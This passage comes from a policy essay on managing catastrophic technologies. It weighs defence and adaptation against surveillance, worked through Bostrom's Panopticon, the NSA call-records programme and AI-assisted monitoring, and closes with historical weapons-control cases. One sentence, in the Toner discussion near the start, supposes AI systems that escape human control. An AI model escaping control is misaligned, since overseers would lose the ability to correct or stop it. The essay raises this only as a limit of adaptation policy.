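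Delaying a capability's release and forecasting its arrival both give defenders more time. Suppose hospitals need 24 months to prepare for a new kind of attack, and the capability spreads 12 months after it first appears. If they start when it appears, they are exposed for 12 months. Delaying release by six months halves this, and a forecast six months before the capability appears lets them start early enough to remove the rest. Neither protects the hospitals unless they use the time to prepare.

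Toner acknowledged that the strategy could fail. AI might advance so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil. Someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already on people's laptops much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. Or the necessary changes might be too hard, for example if the companies that run critical infrastructure can't overhaul their security. She also didn't expect adaptation to work as well against AI systems that escape human control, because people have much more experience with criminals who have new tools than with machines more capable than themselves.

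### Resilience or extraordinary intervention

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that nonproliferation, which restricts who can have powerful AI, makes a society brittle. A single theft can undo safety that depends on keeping a model secret. And if a few companies supply everybody, one flaw affects everybody, much as computer worms once spread because so many people used Microsoft Windows. Narayanan and Kapoor preferred defences at the places where attackers would strike, such as email systems, software and the suppliers of biological materials.

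They divided resilience policies into four groups. The first protects democratic foundations such as a free press, the second builds technical expertise and institutions, and the third includes early warning systems and defences against known risks. They thought people with very different views of AI could support these three groups. The fourth, which includes open release of models, would help if AI remains a tool under human control, but could make a superintelligent system harder to contain. They recommended pursuing this fourth group cautiously and being ready to change course.

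In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan replied to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thought AI dangerous enough to justify extraordinary government action. They argued that an intervention is more extraordinary the more it acts on harms that haven't happened, burdens people who aren't responsible for them, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The order that took Fable 5 offline in June did all three to a large degree. Kapoor and Narayanan accepted that precaution is sometimes warranted, and such an order may be right, but it should need a stronger justification than a grant to a hospital would.

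Supporters of defence and adaptation have drawn on the history of software. Programs called fuzzers, which feed a system huge numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks it, have been finding flaws at superhuman scale for years. Anyone can download them, including criminals, but they became a standard tool of defence, partly because a company can test its own systems more deeply than an outsider can. By contrast, the US government tried to restrict encryption but eventually gave way, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

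Kapoor and Narayanan admitted that in the early days of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. Society could tolerate these attacks because the sites came back. An engineered plague would allow much less learning from mistakes, so the history of software security is weaker evidence about how well defence would work in biology.

Their case for defence is also in tension with the 2025 essay's prediction that AI's economic effects will take decades. The essay expects this delay because organisations have to change how they work. Electric power did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until factory owners had redesigned their buildings around it. Hospitals and power companies have to adopt new defences by the same slow process. Kapoor and Narayanan accepted that attackers don't face this delay, which makes the transition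 risky even if defenders win in the end.

### Clean air, early warning and vaccines

For biology, the proposals are mostly meant to make it harder for any airborne disease to spread. Laboratories can test sewage for traces of new pathogens. Governments can stockpile masks and other protective equipment, and pay for vaccines and antiviral drugs that work on whole families of viruses. Building owners can improve ventilation and filters, or install far-UVC lamps, which inactivate germs in the air with a type of ultraviolet light. Buterin's goal was to make a vaccine available around the world within a month of a pandemic's first detection.

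Such partial measures can together stop an epidemic. An outbreak grows if *R*, the average number of people each infected person infects, is above 1, and shrinks if it is below 1. Suppose a new virus starts with an *R* of 3. Clean air that stops half of all transmission would lower it to 1.5. Masks, tests and staying at home might then stop 36% of what remains, which would bring *R* to 0.96, just below the threshold.

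| Measures | *R* | New cases in the tenth round of infection, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Masks and tests only | 1.92 | about 68,000 |
| Clean air only | 1.5 | about 5,800 |
| Both | 0.96 | about 66 |

Neither measure stops the outbreak alone, but together they do. Buterin described something like this in an imagined pandemic of 2042, in which 60% of people follow simple advice and the disease disappears in two months without compulsion. Clean air also works without warning or knowledge of the particular virus. But it would not stop a pathogen that spreads by food, water or insects, and a more contagious virus would require stronger measures.

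Balvi is one fund working on this. It began in 2021 with an accidental windfall of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu, and pays for open-source research on far-UVC, air quality monitoring, cheap tests, vaccines and software that searches public data for outbreaks. In January 2025 Buterin reported progress on open-source vaccines and growing recognition of the value of healthy indoor air. Good filters in most schools and offices were still a long way off, so the world described in the table's last row remained mostly a plan.

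Some of the biological measures are themselves restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor, like Toner, want companies to screen DNA orders, which is the bottleneck Bostrom proposed. They differ from stricter advocates of nonproliferation mainly in wanting to restrict access to DNA rather than to AI models. Controlling DNA inconveniences fewer people than controlling a general-purpose model, and it also helps against an attacker who uses a textbook instead of AI.

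### Patching and recovery

In software, defenders can use the best AI models to find flaws and write patches before attackers get similarly capable models. They can also pay outsiders to report flaws. Some attacks will still succeed, so Bernardi and colleagues recommended backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting an electricity grid. Toner suggested recovery plans for the whole economy.

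Anthropic's Project Glasswing, for example, gave selected defenders early access to Mythos so that they could use the buffer for patching. Kapoor and Narayanan called Glasswing important but insufficient, because schools, hospitals, small businesses and power grid operators often lack the staff to defend themselves.

Finding flaws faster solves only part of the problem, because users must also install the repairs. Suppose a software company cuts the time it takes to find and repair a flaw from 60 days to five, but a hospital still takes 90 days to install the repair. The hospital's total wait falls from 150 days to 95, or by little more than a third. During those 90 days, attackers can study the published repair to learn what the flaw was. A technician who installs updates promptly may help such a hospital more than a better model would.

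### Who pays

Many defences benefit people who don't pay for them. Suppose a security upgrade costs a company $100,000 and saves it $20,000, but saves its customers and neighbours $300,000. Society as a whole would gain from the upgrade, but the company won't buy it. Nielsen thought d/acc hadn't explained how to make safety profitable enough. He noted that Covid vaccine makers captured almost none of the value they created, and thought the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit.

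Buterin later suggested a partial answer, which was to make owners of equipment liable if an AI hacks it and uses it to cause a catastrophe. The company in the example would then have a reason to buy the upgrade. A school that could not afford to replace its old computer system would only face ruin, so it would also need a grant.

Governments are the obvious source of such grants, but Kapoor and Narayanan thought they neglect resilience because it needs legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies. A president, by contrast, can restrict a company with one order. Kapoor and Narayanan wanted ordinary government to work better, which is sensible, but a strategy that depends on this may be delayed by the same obstacles that have kept anyone from carrying it out so far.

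### Weapons with no affordable defence

Bostrom argued that if no affordable protection against a weapon is possible, the world will stay vulnerable permanently unless people lose the technology. He thought there might be no possible protection against nuclear weapons.

Nielsen agreed that this limits d/acc. Humanity has coped with threats such as acid rain and the ozone hole because it noticed the damage and responded, and he saw d/acc as a way to strengthen that habit. It would be very sensible in a friendly world. But if recipes for ruin exist, he thought the only sensible policy was probably to avoid discovering them, and d/acc offers no way to do that.

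One reply is that a society may survive a weapon it can't block. A roof can't stop a nuclear bomb, but if most deaths would come from the collapse of supplies, food stores and independent power could prevent many of them. Such measures could keep the damage below Bostrom's threshold for devastation. A comment in the forum discussion *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)* argued that each protective invention makes the technologies still in Bostrom's urn less dangerous, as a century of medical progress has done for pandemics.

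Defence and adaptation work better against some weapons than others. Food stores won't save a country whose cities have all been destroyed. The number of attackers also matters. If *n* attackers act independently and any one success would be devastating, a defence that stops each attack with probability *d* stops them all with probability *d*^*n*. For an even chance of survival, *d* has to be about 93% against ten attackers and 99.93% against a thousand. Few defences are that reliable. A broad vaccine might be, since it could stop a thousand releases of the same virus as easily as one, but if the virus could evade the vaccine, all thousand would succeed.

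A defence that would be hopeless against a thousand attackers may be good enough against ten, so supporters of defence have a reason to want some restriction too. Where even one attack is too many and no defence is good enough, adaptation offers little except time, and somebody would have to stop the attackers before they act.

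## The case for surveillance

To stop an attacker before he acts, the police have to find him, which is hard when almost anybody could be one. If nobody can withhold a weapon or defend against it, and its holder isn't afraid to die, the police can stop him only between his first preparations and the attack, and only if they can see what he is doing.

Surveillance can also help against more than one kind of weapon. An officer who can see a person's workbench might notice them making a bomb or a virus, whereas air filters don't stop bombs and uranium inspections don't detect viruses. Bostrom thought it plausible that a state making full use of existing technology could already deal with a considerable share of such threats. He expected everyday benefits too. If constant monitoring nearly eliminated crime, governments could spend less on courts and prisons and impose milder penalties, and strangers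 could trust each other more.

How well surveillance works depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether the police can tell them apart from activities they don't want to forbid. The police have a good chance of stopping someone whose bomb takes a year and a shed full of equipment to build, but a much worse chance of stopping someone who can make a pathogen in an afternoon, using the same movements as any laboratory technician.

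### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom described a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very intense surveillance might look like. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century design for a prison in which one guard could see into every cell. In Bostrom's scenario, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and which objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, the software sends the recording to a monitoring station, where an officer can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a drone or a police unit.

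People may take the tag off only where other sensors can monitor them, which includes most rooms and vehicles. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until they are needed for an investigation. Both software and people monitor the officers for abuse. Encryption wouldn't protect a plotter, because the cameras would record his keyboard and screen. Bostrom gave the tag an Orwellian name to remind readers what else governments could do with it.

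Bostrom calculated that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1% of world output. He offered $140 as a price that might be reached soon, not as an estimate of the cost in 2019. At that price, covering today's population of roughly 8.3 billion would cost $1.16 trillion a year. This is still just under 1% of world output, which is now around $120 trillion at market exchange rates, and less than half of what governments spend on their armed forces. Poor countries would need help to pay, because $140 is 14% of output per person in a country where that output is $1,000.

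### Building the system before anyone needs it

Bostrom considered building a surveillance system early and holding most of its capacity in reserve, because a dangerous discovery could spread long before anyone finished building one. He quoted a warning by the writer Julian Sanchez about compulsory home cameras that the police were allowed to switch on only with a warrant. Sanchez wrote that the police might respect the law for years, but the cameras would be hard to remove and very tempting to a government that panicked or turned malicious.

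Bostrom replied that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a reckless one begun in a crisis. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a crisis that leads to a rushed system, and a rushed system has a 20% chance of ending in tyranny. Waiting carries a 6% risk of tyranny, so a careful system with a 5% risk is slightly safer. But if the chance of a crisis is only 10%, waiting carries a 2% risk, and building the careful system more than doubles it to 5%. Bostrom added that even a net increase in the risk of tyranny might be worth accepting if the system protected civilization from mass destruction.

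A reserve system would also have practical problems. Nobody could hand out eight billion tags in a few days, so people would already have to be wearing them, or carrying phones that could do the same job. Engineers would need to test the software on real recordings of ordinary life to learn how often it made mistakes. A reserve that worked on the first day would therefore involve a good deal of surveillance beforehand.

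Bostrom saw weighty arguments on both sides and gave no overall verdict on whether anyone should build the Panopticon.

### Eight million innocent suspects

Plotters are so rare that even a very accurate system would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose one person in a million is planning mass destruction, or 8,000 out of 8 billion. A system that catches 99.9% of them finds 7,992 and misses eight. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, it flags about 8 million innocent people, so a flagged person has only about a one in 1,000 chance of being a plotter.

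In general, the number of innocent people flagged for each plotter caught is about

*f* / (*s* × *π*)

where *f* is the share of innocent people whom the system wrongly flags, *s* is the share of plotters it catches and *π* is the share of the population who are plotters. Because *π* is one in a million, *f* has to be tiny before the ratio becomes tolerable.

Bostrom thought that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. To stay within that ratio, a surveillance system could wrongly flag only about one in 10,000 innocent people, and the state would still imprison 800,000 of them.

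In the Panopticon, though, a flag leads to a second look by an officer rather than straight to prison. The last row of the table shows the result if the officer clears 99% of the innocent people and keeps the flag on 99.9% of the plotters.

| System | Innocent people still under suspicion | Plotters missed | Innocent people per plotter caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flags 0.1% | 8 million | 8 | about 1,000 |
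| Wrongly flags 0.01% | 800,000 | 8 | about 100 |
| Wrongly flags 0.1%, then an officer checks | 80,000 | 16 | about 10 |

A second check greatly reduces the number of false suspects, but it also gives the system another chance to wrongly clear a plotter. Missing eight or 16 of the 8,000 plotters would be a remarkable success if each could destroy one building, but a failure if any one of them could start a plague that killed billions. To have a 99% chance of catching all 8,000, the system could miss only about one plotter in 800,000 on average.

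The Panopticon would run all the time, whereas these figures treat the search as a single event. If it wrongly flagged a random 0.1% of people every day, it would flag about 31% of the world's population at least once in a year. Those 8 million cases a day would occupy 500,000 officers working eight-hour shifts if each case took half an hour. Bostrom suggested that 100 randomly chosen citizens could instead watch each anonymised recording and vote on whether to pass it to the authorities. With 8 million recordings a day, each person on Earth would have to watch one about every ten days.

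The police could reduce the number of false suspects by watching fewer people. If only the 180,000 authors in Sotos's model could make a pathogen, a system that wrongly flagged 0.1% of them would produce 180 false suspects, whom a small team could interview. Bostrom also considered making only "individuals of heightened concern" wear the tags, or keeping them away from dangerous equipment. Both measures are much milder than prison, but someone would have to compile a list of these individuals, probably using information about everyone else.

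### What bulk telephone records achieved

The best evidence on whether mass surveillance catches plotters comes from a much simpler programme, which the former contractor Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. The US National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting the numbers, times and durations of nearly all calls from certain American telephone companies, but not what people said. An analyst could search for a number only after one of 22 officials found reasonable grounds to link it to terrorism. The analyst could then retrieve every number in contact with it, and repeat this step twice with the numbers found. If each phone had contact with 100 others and none overlapped, a single search would reach about a million phones.

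The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency with access to classified material, assessed the programme's results in its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014). It could not identify any case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years the programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown terrorism suspect, who wasn't planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. The records did help to confirm suspicions about known people, and to show that some foreign plots had no American connection, which saved investigators time.

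Three of the board's five members wanted to end the programme. Rachel Brand, who dissented, compared it to a precaution whose value might become clear only when the next large plot arose. She cited testimony by the FBI's director that such records would have given investigators an opportunity to prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001. Elisebeth Collins Cook, the other dissenter, argued that the programme was also valuable because it helped investigators set priorities and gave them peace of mind. She pointed out that analysts had looked at less than 0.0001% of people's information.

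Brand was right that a few years without a plot prove little. If a plot that only this database could expose occurred once every 20 years on average, there would be about a 70% chance of seeing none in seven years. But that argument could justify almost any programme indefinitely, so it was reasonable for the majority to ask for strong evidence before accepting the loss of privacy. Even Brand and Cook wanted to remove the third round of contacts, which in the example above would cut the reach of a search from a million phones to about 10,000.

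Congress replaced the programme in 2015 with a narrower one, which did little better. The NSA still received 434 million records in 2018, covering more than 19 million phone numbers, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. From 2015 to 2019 the agency wrote 15 reports that drew on these records, and only two gave the FBI information it didn't already have (Setzer 2020, *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report*). One led agents to vet a person and take no further action, and the other led to a foreign intelligence investigation. The NSA suspended the programme in early 2019 because it had trouble complying with the programme's rules.

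This is good evidence that collecting large amounts of information doesn't by itself catch terrorists. It is weaker evidence about the Panopticon, because call records can reveal plotters who phone each other but not a man working alone in his kitchen, whom a camera might catch.

### What AI analysis has changed

A shortage of people to do the watching used to limit surveillance more than a shortage of cameras did. If one officer could watch ten people at once, watching everyone in the world for one eight-hour shift would take 830 million officers. AI software can now do most of the routine watching and reading, and language models can sort messages by topic or political opinion after seeing a few examples.

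Governments already use automated surveillance tools. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) describes Russia's Oculus project, which automatically detects forbidden text online and monitors the people who share it. A Chinese system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, reportedly links identity cards to physical characteristics and searches for behaviour that might indicate instability. Officials have sometimes acted on its results even when the probabilities were uncertain. These tools have also become easier to build. In February 2025, OpenAI banned accounts it attributed to China that had used ChatGPT to debug a program for finding human rights protests on social media.

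AI has therefore made the Panopticon much more feasible than it was when Bostrom described it, but plotters are so rare that even a low error rate could still mean most of the people flagged are innocent. An earlier American programme, SKYNET, analysed the communication records of 55 million people to estimate who had links to terrorism. Wrongly flagging just 0.1% of them would have produced 55,000 false suspects. Errors may also fall mostly on certain groups. Hussain cited research in which facial analysis systems made the most mistakes with darker-skinned women and the fewest with lighter-skinned men.

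Better software might greatly reduce false alarms, partly because engineers can measure them on millions of ordinary people. Measuring how often a system misses plotters is much harder. To be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 0.1% of them, engineers would have to test it on about 3,000 known plotters without missing one. There have been far too few attempts at mass destruction for that, and a new weapon would involve preparations that no earlier plotter had made. Tests with actors would help, but actors may not behave like people who are really trying to hide.

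AI also makes the collected data easier to steal. Hackers reportedly used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to break into Mexican government systems and copy data on more than 100 million people. A database of everyone's movements and conversations would attract many more thieves, including the attackers the system was supposed to catch.

### What being watched does to people

People who think the government is watching may avoid lawful activities. Lawyers call this a chilling effect. Courts and scholars have often doubted that anyone could prove it, since researchers would have to count things that people decided not to do. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) looked for one in the traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects that the US Department of Homeland Security associated with terrorism, such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks. It compared monthly page views before and after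 the Snowden revelations of June 2013, using data that covered 32 months and 81 million views.

Traffic to the articles fell immediately, and its longer-term trend also changed. Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016), a summary from the research group where Penney was a fellow, put the drop at nearly 30%, while the news site Common Dreams (2016) reported 20%. The figures may differ because Penney both compared simple averages and fitted a model that allowed for existing trends. Very few of those readers can have been terrorists, so most of those who stayed away were probably students, journalists and people who were just curious.

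The news reached everyone, so Penney had no unaffected group to compare them with. He used popular articles and articles on other security topics instead, and considered whether wars had distorted the numbers. He also asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid each subject if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), slightly below the midpoint. The effect on reading seems real but moderate, at least where reading an encyclopedia is legal.

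Speech may suffer more when people expect punishment. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) models how much dissent a person chooses to express under an authority that punishes what it won't tolerate. The choice depends partly on how much dissent the person wants to express when surveillance is imperfect, but when it is perfect, people who are bold enough speak out anyway and the rest censor themselves. A government would then find it hard to tell contented citizens from frightened ones, and might not learn about a grievance until it was serious.

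Self-censorship can also hold back peaceful change. Schneier, in *How Surveillance Inhibits Freedom of Expression*, argued that if pervasive surveillance had existed during Prohibition, Americans would have talked less about the harm it was doing, and the ban might still be law. Before a majority can change its mind, some people usually have to break a rule or criticise it in private. The oversight board expected the telephone programme to discourage journalists' sources and make it harder for campaign groups to speak confidentially with their members. Bostrom accepted that people who feel permanently on the record might become blander and more guarded. He limited his case to suppressing acts that a very large majority strongly opposes, but cameras installed to detect bombs can also be used to find forbidden books.

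### Reciprocal transparency

In his 1998 book *The Transparent Society*, the scientist and novelist David Brin proposed letting citizens watch the powerful, as well as the reverse. He imagined two cities with cameras on every lamp post and very little street crime. In one, only the police see the pictures, while in the other anybody can look through any camera, including those inside police headquarters. Brin thought the cameras were coming anyway, so he cared mainly about who would control them. People who film an arrest on their phones already practise a small version of his idea.

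Under reciprocal transparency, everyone watches everyone else, so there is no need to find a final watchman who can be trusted. But equal access to information doesn't give people equal power. A police officer who sees a citizen break the law can arrest him, while a citizen who sees an officer break it can only complain and hope that a court or newspaper takes an interest. Ordinary people can also be cruel to those they watch, so someone with an unpopular religion or unusual private life may fear his neighbours more than the police.

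The design causes particular problems with dangerous technologies. If everyone could see inside a laboratory that worked with deadly viruses, some viewers would learn how to make them. Plotters could also watch the police through the cameras and leave before they arrived. Officials would have to close some of the cameras to the public, and people would have to trust them not to close too many. Public viewing is therefore better suited to keeping ordinary policing honest than to finding people who want to build weapons.

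### Structured transparency

Another approach is to reveal only the answer to a permitted question. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a dog that sniffs luggage for bombs. If the dog doesn't react, the guard learns that the bag is probably safe without seeing the owner's clothes, medicine or letters. Structured transparency means designing a system to enforce preset rules about who can learn what, when they can learn it, and what they may do with it.

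Cryptography can do something similar with data. Suppose the police want to know whether a customer has bought more than 10 kilograms of a certain chemical. One shop has sold him 7 kilograms and another 4. Each shop splits its number into three random-looking pieces and sends one to each of three independent computers.

| | Computer A | Computer B | Computer C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First shop | 20 | −35 | 22 | 7 |
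| Second shop | −9 | 30 | −17 | 4 |
| Total | 11 | −5 | 5 | 11 |

Each computer adds up its own pieces and gets a total that reveals nothing useful by itself, but the three totals add up to 11 kilograms. Real systems choose the pieces more carefully so that they reveal nothing at all, and can use further steps to show only that the combined total is above 10, without revealing the exact figure.

Trask and colleagues divided the task into five parts. Input privacy keeps the shops' records hidden from the computers that process them, and output privacy stops the police from working out the records from the answer. Input verification shows that the records really came from the shops, and output verification shows that the computers did the calculation correctly. Flow governance determines who can change the rules. Bostrom thought a surveillance system might work like this, operating only if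 several independent parties agreed.

The method eases two old problems. First, information tends to come in bundles, so a video of a suspect also shows everyone else in the room. Cryptography can separate out the one fact that matters. Second, surveillance needs auditors, who have traditionally had to see the private data themselves. With these tools, an auditor can check that a search followed the rules without reading anyone's records. Trask and colleagues admitted that no tool fully prevents copying, because someone who legitimately receives information can usually pass it on.

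Structured transparency doesn't make a search more accurate, however. A farmer may have a good reason to buy 11 kilograms of the chemical, but to find out, an officer will still have to look at his private life. A plotter who pays cash under a false name may not appear in the records. Analysing continuous video from billions of people in this way would also take far more computation than adding two purchases, and in 2020 some of the methods that best protect privacy were slow even for fairly simple tasks.

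Somebody also has to decide which questions are permitted. Trask and colleagues warned that a flow of information can be ideal for the people who design it and harmful to everyone else. The computation that finds a buyer of explosives could also find everyone who donated to an opposition party, and the cryptography would protect both searches equally well.

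## What earlier technologies did to social order

Rulers have tried to control dangerous weapons for nearly nine centuries, so there is some evidence about what works. Much of it is hard to interpret, because governments often tried several things at once, and when a weapon stayed rare, the rules may not have been the reason. But these cases involve real weapons and governments, unlike the easy nukes thought experiment.

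### The ban on archers

In 1139 the Second Lateran Council, a meeting of nearly a thousand senior churchmen in Rome, forbade archers to shoot at Christians. Marek (2023), in *Zakaz używania łuku i kuszy w średniowiecznej myśli Kościoła katolickiego o wojnie*, found that the ban covered ordinary bows as well as crossbows, though people often describe it as a ban on crossbows alone. In the translation printed in Medieval Sourcebook's *The Canons of the Second Lateran Council, 1123* (the title has the wrong year), the council condemned the "deadly and God-detested art" of slingers and archers. The translator thought the decree might refer only to shooting contests held for wagers.

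Offenders faced anathema, a solemn expulsion from the church, but Marek found that the ban had little effect on how armies fought. Theologians and lawyers decided that it didn't apply in a just war, and most rulers considered their own wars just. A king who obeyed would also have faced enemies who still used archers. Marek concluded that the council was mainly trying to limit war itself. Another of its decrees banned fighting from Wednesday evening to Monday morning each week.

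Bows and crossbows threatened the social order because they were cheap. Rogers (1993), in *The Military Revolutions of the Hundred Years’ War*, put the cost of a thirteenth-century knight's horses, armour and weapons at about £32, more than ten years' wages for a foot archer. A crossbowman could later equip himself for about a fortieth of that. In the fourteenth century, ordinary foot soldiers with longbows and pikes began to defeat mounted knights.

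Battles then became much deadlier. When 900 knights fought at Brémule in 1119, only three died, partly because a captured knight was worth a ransom. Common soldiers weren't worth ransoming, and they often killed enemies who tried to surrender. At Courtrai in 1302, Flemish townsmen killed a thousand French knights.

Ordinary people also gained political power. Most of the English rebels of 1381 had longbows, and they ended the poll tax, though they failed in some of their other aims. Rogers linked the rise of the House of Commons to the rise of the English archer, without claiming that one simply caused the other. Charles VI of France gave up a plan to train everyone with the bow when he realised that the archers together would be stronger than the nobles. France never produced archers to match England's, and Rogers thought this helped explain many of its defeats.

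### Cannon against castles

Siege cannon strengthened kings, whereas longbows gave some power to commoners. In the early fourteenth century, the French writer Pierre Dubois complained that a castle could hardly be taken within a year and that the conquest cost more than it was worth. Before such cannon, a noble with good walls could therefore ignore his king much of the time.

Cannon reached Europe by the 1320s but made little difference to sieges for about a century. Gunners shot over the walls to wreck houses, then waited for the defenders to run out of food. Even with many large guns, the English needed nearly six months to starve out Rouen in 1418–19.

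Between 1400 and 1430, gunsmiths made several improvements that reinforced one another. They lengthened the barrels of large guns from about 1 or 1.5 times the width of the ball to three times or more, so the expanding gas pushed the ball for longer and it left the gun faster. Powder makers began to mix gunpowder wet and dry it into grains, which some gunners thought made it three times as powerful. A new way of refining ore made iron cheaper, and the price of cannon fell by about a third. Harfleur held out against a siege for more than three months in 1440, but only 17 days in 1449. A contemporary English list named a hundred strongpoints that the French captured in 1450 alone.

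A small gun was cheap, but few nobles could afford a siege train of heavy ones. By 1442 the French government spent more than twice as much on artillery as on arrows, lances and other traditional equipment. Rogers described a cycle in which guns let a king control more territory, the territory paid more tax, and the tax bought more guns. He cited an estimate that the tax revenue of Western European central governments doubled per person, after inflation, between 1450 and 1500. In Spain, Ferdinand and Isabella used about 180 guns to conquer Granada in ten years, after its strongholds had held out against their predecessors for centuries.

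Defences took roughly a century to catch up with cannon. By the 1520s to 1540s, engineers were building low fortresses with thick earthen walls that could withstand cannon fire, and long sieges returned. But the kings had already won by then, and the nobles didn't regain their independence because attacking or holding such fortresses took large armies and a great deal of money.

### Did guns or governments come first?

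*Guns and Government* (Morillo, 1995) tests whether gunpowder created the modern state by examining Japan, where guns arrived on a known date. According to *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a Japanese government text from MLIT, Portuguese traders sheltered from a storm at the island of Tanegashima in 1543, and its lord bought two of their muskets and told a swordsmith to copy them.

Morillo found that Japan's regional lords, called daimyo, began building strong governments around 1477, during a long period of civil war and decades before guns arrived in 1543. They surveyed land, collected taxes and paid soldiers in rice or cash instead of giving them estates. One daimyo's advice, written down around 1481, was to buy a hundred spears rather than one famous sword. One family had an army of 10,000 in 1559, when muskets were still rare. Morillo concluded that drilled infantry depends on a government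 strong enough to gather and train it, and that guns only sped up a change already under way.

The Japanese case is good evidence about muskets and infantry but weaker evidence about siege cannon, because the Japanese made few heavy guns and so had no equivalent of the fall of Harfleur. Rogers and Morillo may both be largely right. A French king needed a working treasury before he could buy a siege train, and the siege train then made his treasury much larger. If so, gunpowder mostly strengthened rulers who were already organised enough to use it.

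### Did Japan give up the gun?

Advocates of restriction often cite Noel Perrin's book *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), which argues that the Japanese, after making some of the best guns in the world, turned away from them for over 200 years after 1637. Kirkus Reviews called this history's one successful attempt at turning back the clock.

Historians have found much wrong with this story. *Overcoming Myths about Japanese Sword-Hunting and Firearms Control* (Enomoto, 2018) disputed the widely held belief that strict Japanese gun control goes back centuries. *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (Howell, 2009) found that guns were surprisingly common in villages, where farmers used them to kill or frighten animals that damaged crops. When the ruler Toyotomi Hideyoshi confiscated weapons from peasants in the 1580s and 1590s, he was looking for swords, according to the online encyclopedia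 Samurai Archives. Rules about peasants' guns began only in 1657 and made allowances for hunters and for farmers troubled by wild boar. Warriors kept guns too. A Dutchman who visited in the early nineteenth century saw a marching party with many matchlocks, their fuses lit.

The Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed from 1603, restricted the making and owning of guns, but the largest declines were in the use of guns in war and the effort to improve them. Morillo argues that this happened because the Tokugawa had ended the wars between the daimyo, so no Japanese ruler gained much from a better gun and all of them had reason to fear change. From the 1840s, amid worries about masterless samurai and other disorderly people, villagers' guns came to be seen as weapons again.

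Japan therefore kept the peace for more than two centuries with plenty of guns in the country. But the peace depended on having little contact with foreigners and one government with authority over every serious rival. It also had serious drawbacks. The Tokugawa turned social classes into legal castes and largely stopped people from rising in status, which left the country with few peaceful ways to change.

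### Dynamite

Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867 as a safer explosive for mining and construction. He tried to control it through patents and his own factories, but competitors soon made imitations, and eventually there were as many as 125 varieties. Strong demand from railways and mines made governments reluctant to restrict it, according to Boyd Brown's review of Cronin's book in Law and colleagues. Armies found it too violent and unstable for artillery, so terrorists learned to make small dynamite bombs before soldiers did.

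Revolutionaries in the People's Will killed Tsar Alexander II with bombs in 1881, but his successor was more repressive. Irish republicans known as Fenians bombed British cities from 1881 to 1885, and on one day in January 1885 they hit both the Tower of London and the House of Commons. They killed very few people, and several of the dead were bombers. The worst attack on Wall Street, in 1920, killed 30 people and wounded over 300, according to *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones* (Hammes, 2020).

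Cronin collected reports of 1,291 bombings and found that the vast majority happened within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory. This suggests that bombers used explosives they could get nearby, but it doesn't prove it, because factories, railways and angry workers tended to be in the same industrial regions.

Dynamite may also have mattered less than its reputation suggests. Between 1894 and 1901, anarchists used pistols, a knife and a sharpened file to kill a French president, a Spanish prime minister, an Austrian empress, an Italian king and an American president. In Sarajevo in 1914, one conspirator threw a bomb at Archduke Franz Ferdinand and failed to kill him, and another then shot him. The shooting killed two people, but governments turned it into a world war. The damage from a small attack can therefore depend mostly on how states respond.

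Britain responded to dynamite with licensing and early punishment. A law of 1875 regulated explosives factories and stores. In 1883 Parliament rushed through another that made it a crime to possess explosives in suspicious circumstances unless the owner could show a lawful purpose. This let the police arrest a bomber before he had hurt anyone, which is consistent with Shavell's argument for earlier penalties. London's police also set up a special branch to watch the Fenians. Other governments cooperated against anarchists, first at a conference in Rome in 1898 and then through a secret agreement, signed in St Petersburg in 1904, to share information and expel suspects.

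Hammes argued that regulation reduced bombings in Europe, while those in the United States, which failed to regulate, continued until the country dealt with the social causes. He counted 216 bombings by American anarchists and trade unionists from 1867 to 1934, or about three a year. The *New York Times* reported about one a month in Chicago alone in 1908, which suggests that many people were using bombs for other purposes, such as extortion. The comparison with Europe is useful but does not isolate the effect of regulation, because European governments were also legalising unions and widening the vote in those decades. Parsons had expected dynamite to make police and armies useless, but they survived it quite easily.

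### The Kalashnikov

The AK-47 began as a state secret. The Soviet army adopted it in 1948, but Stalin didn't even give it to his North Korean allies during the Korean War. Outsiders got a good look at it in 1956, when newspapers printed a photograph of a Hungarian rebel holding one. Nikita Khrushchev then used the rifle to win friends and earn money abroad. Within a few years factories in China, Egypt, Poland and East Germany were making it, and Yugoslavia had copied it without permission.

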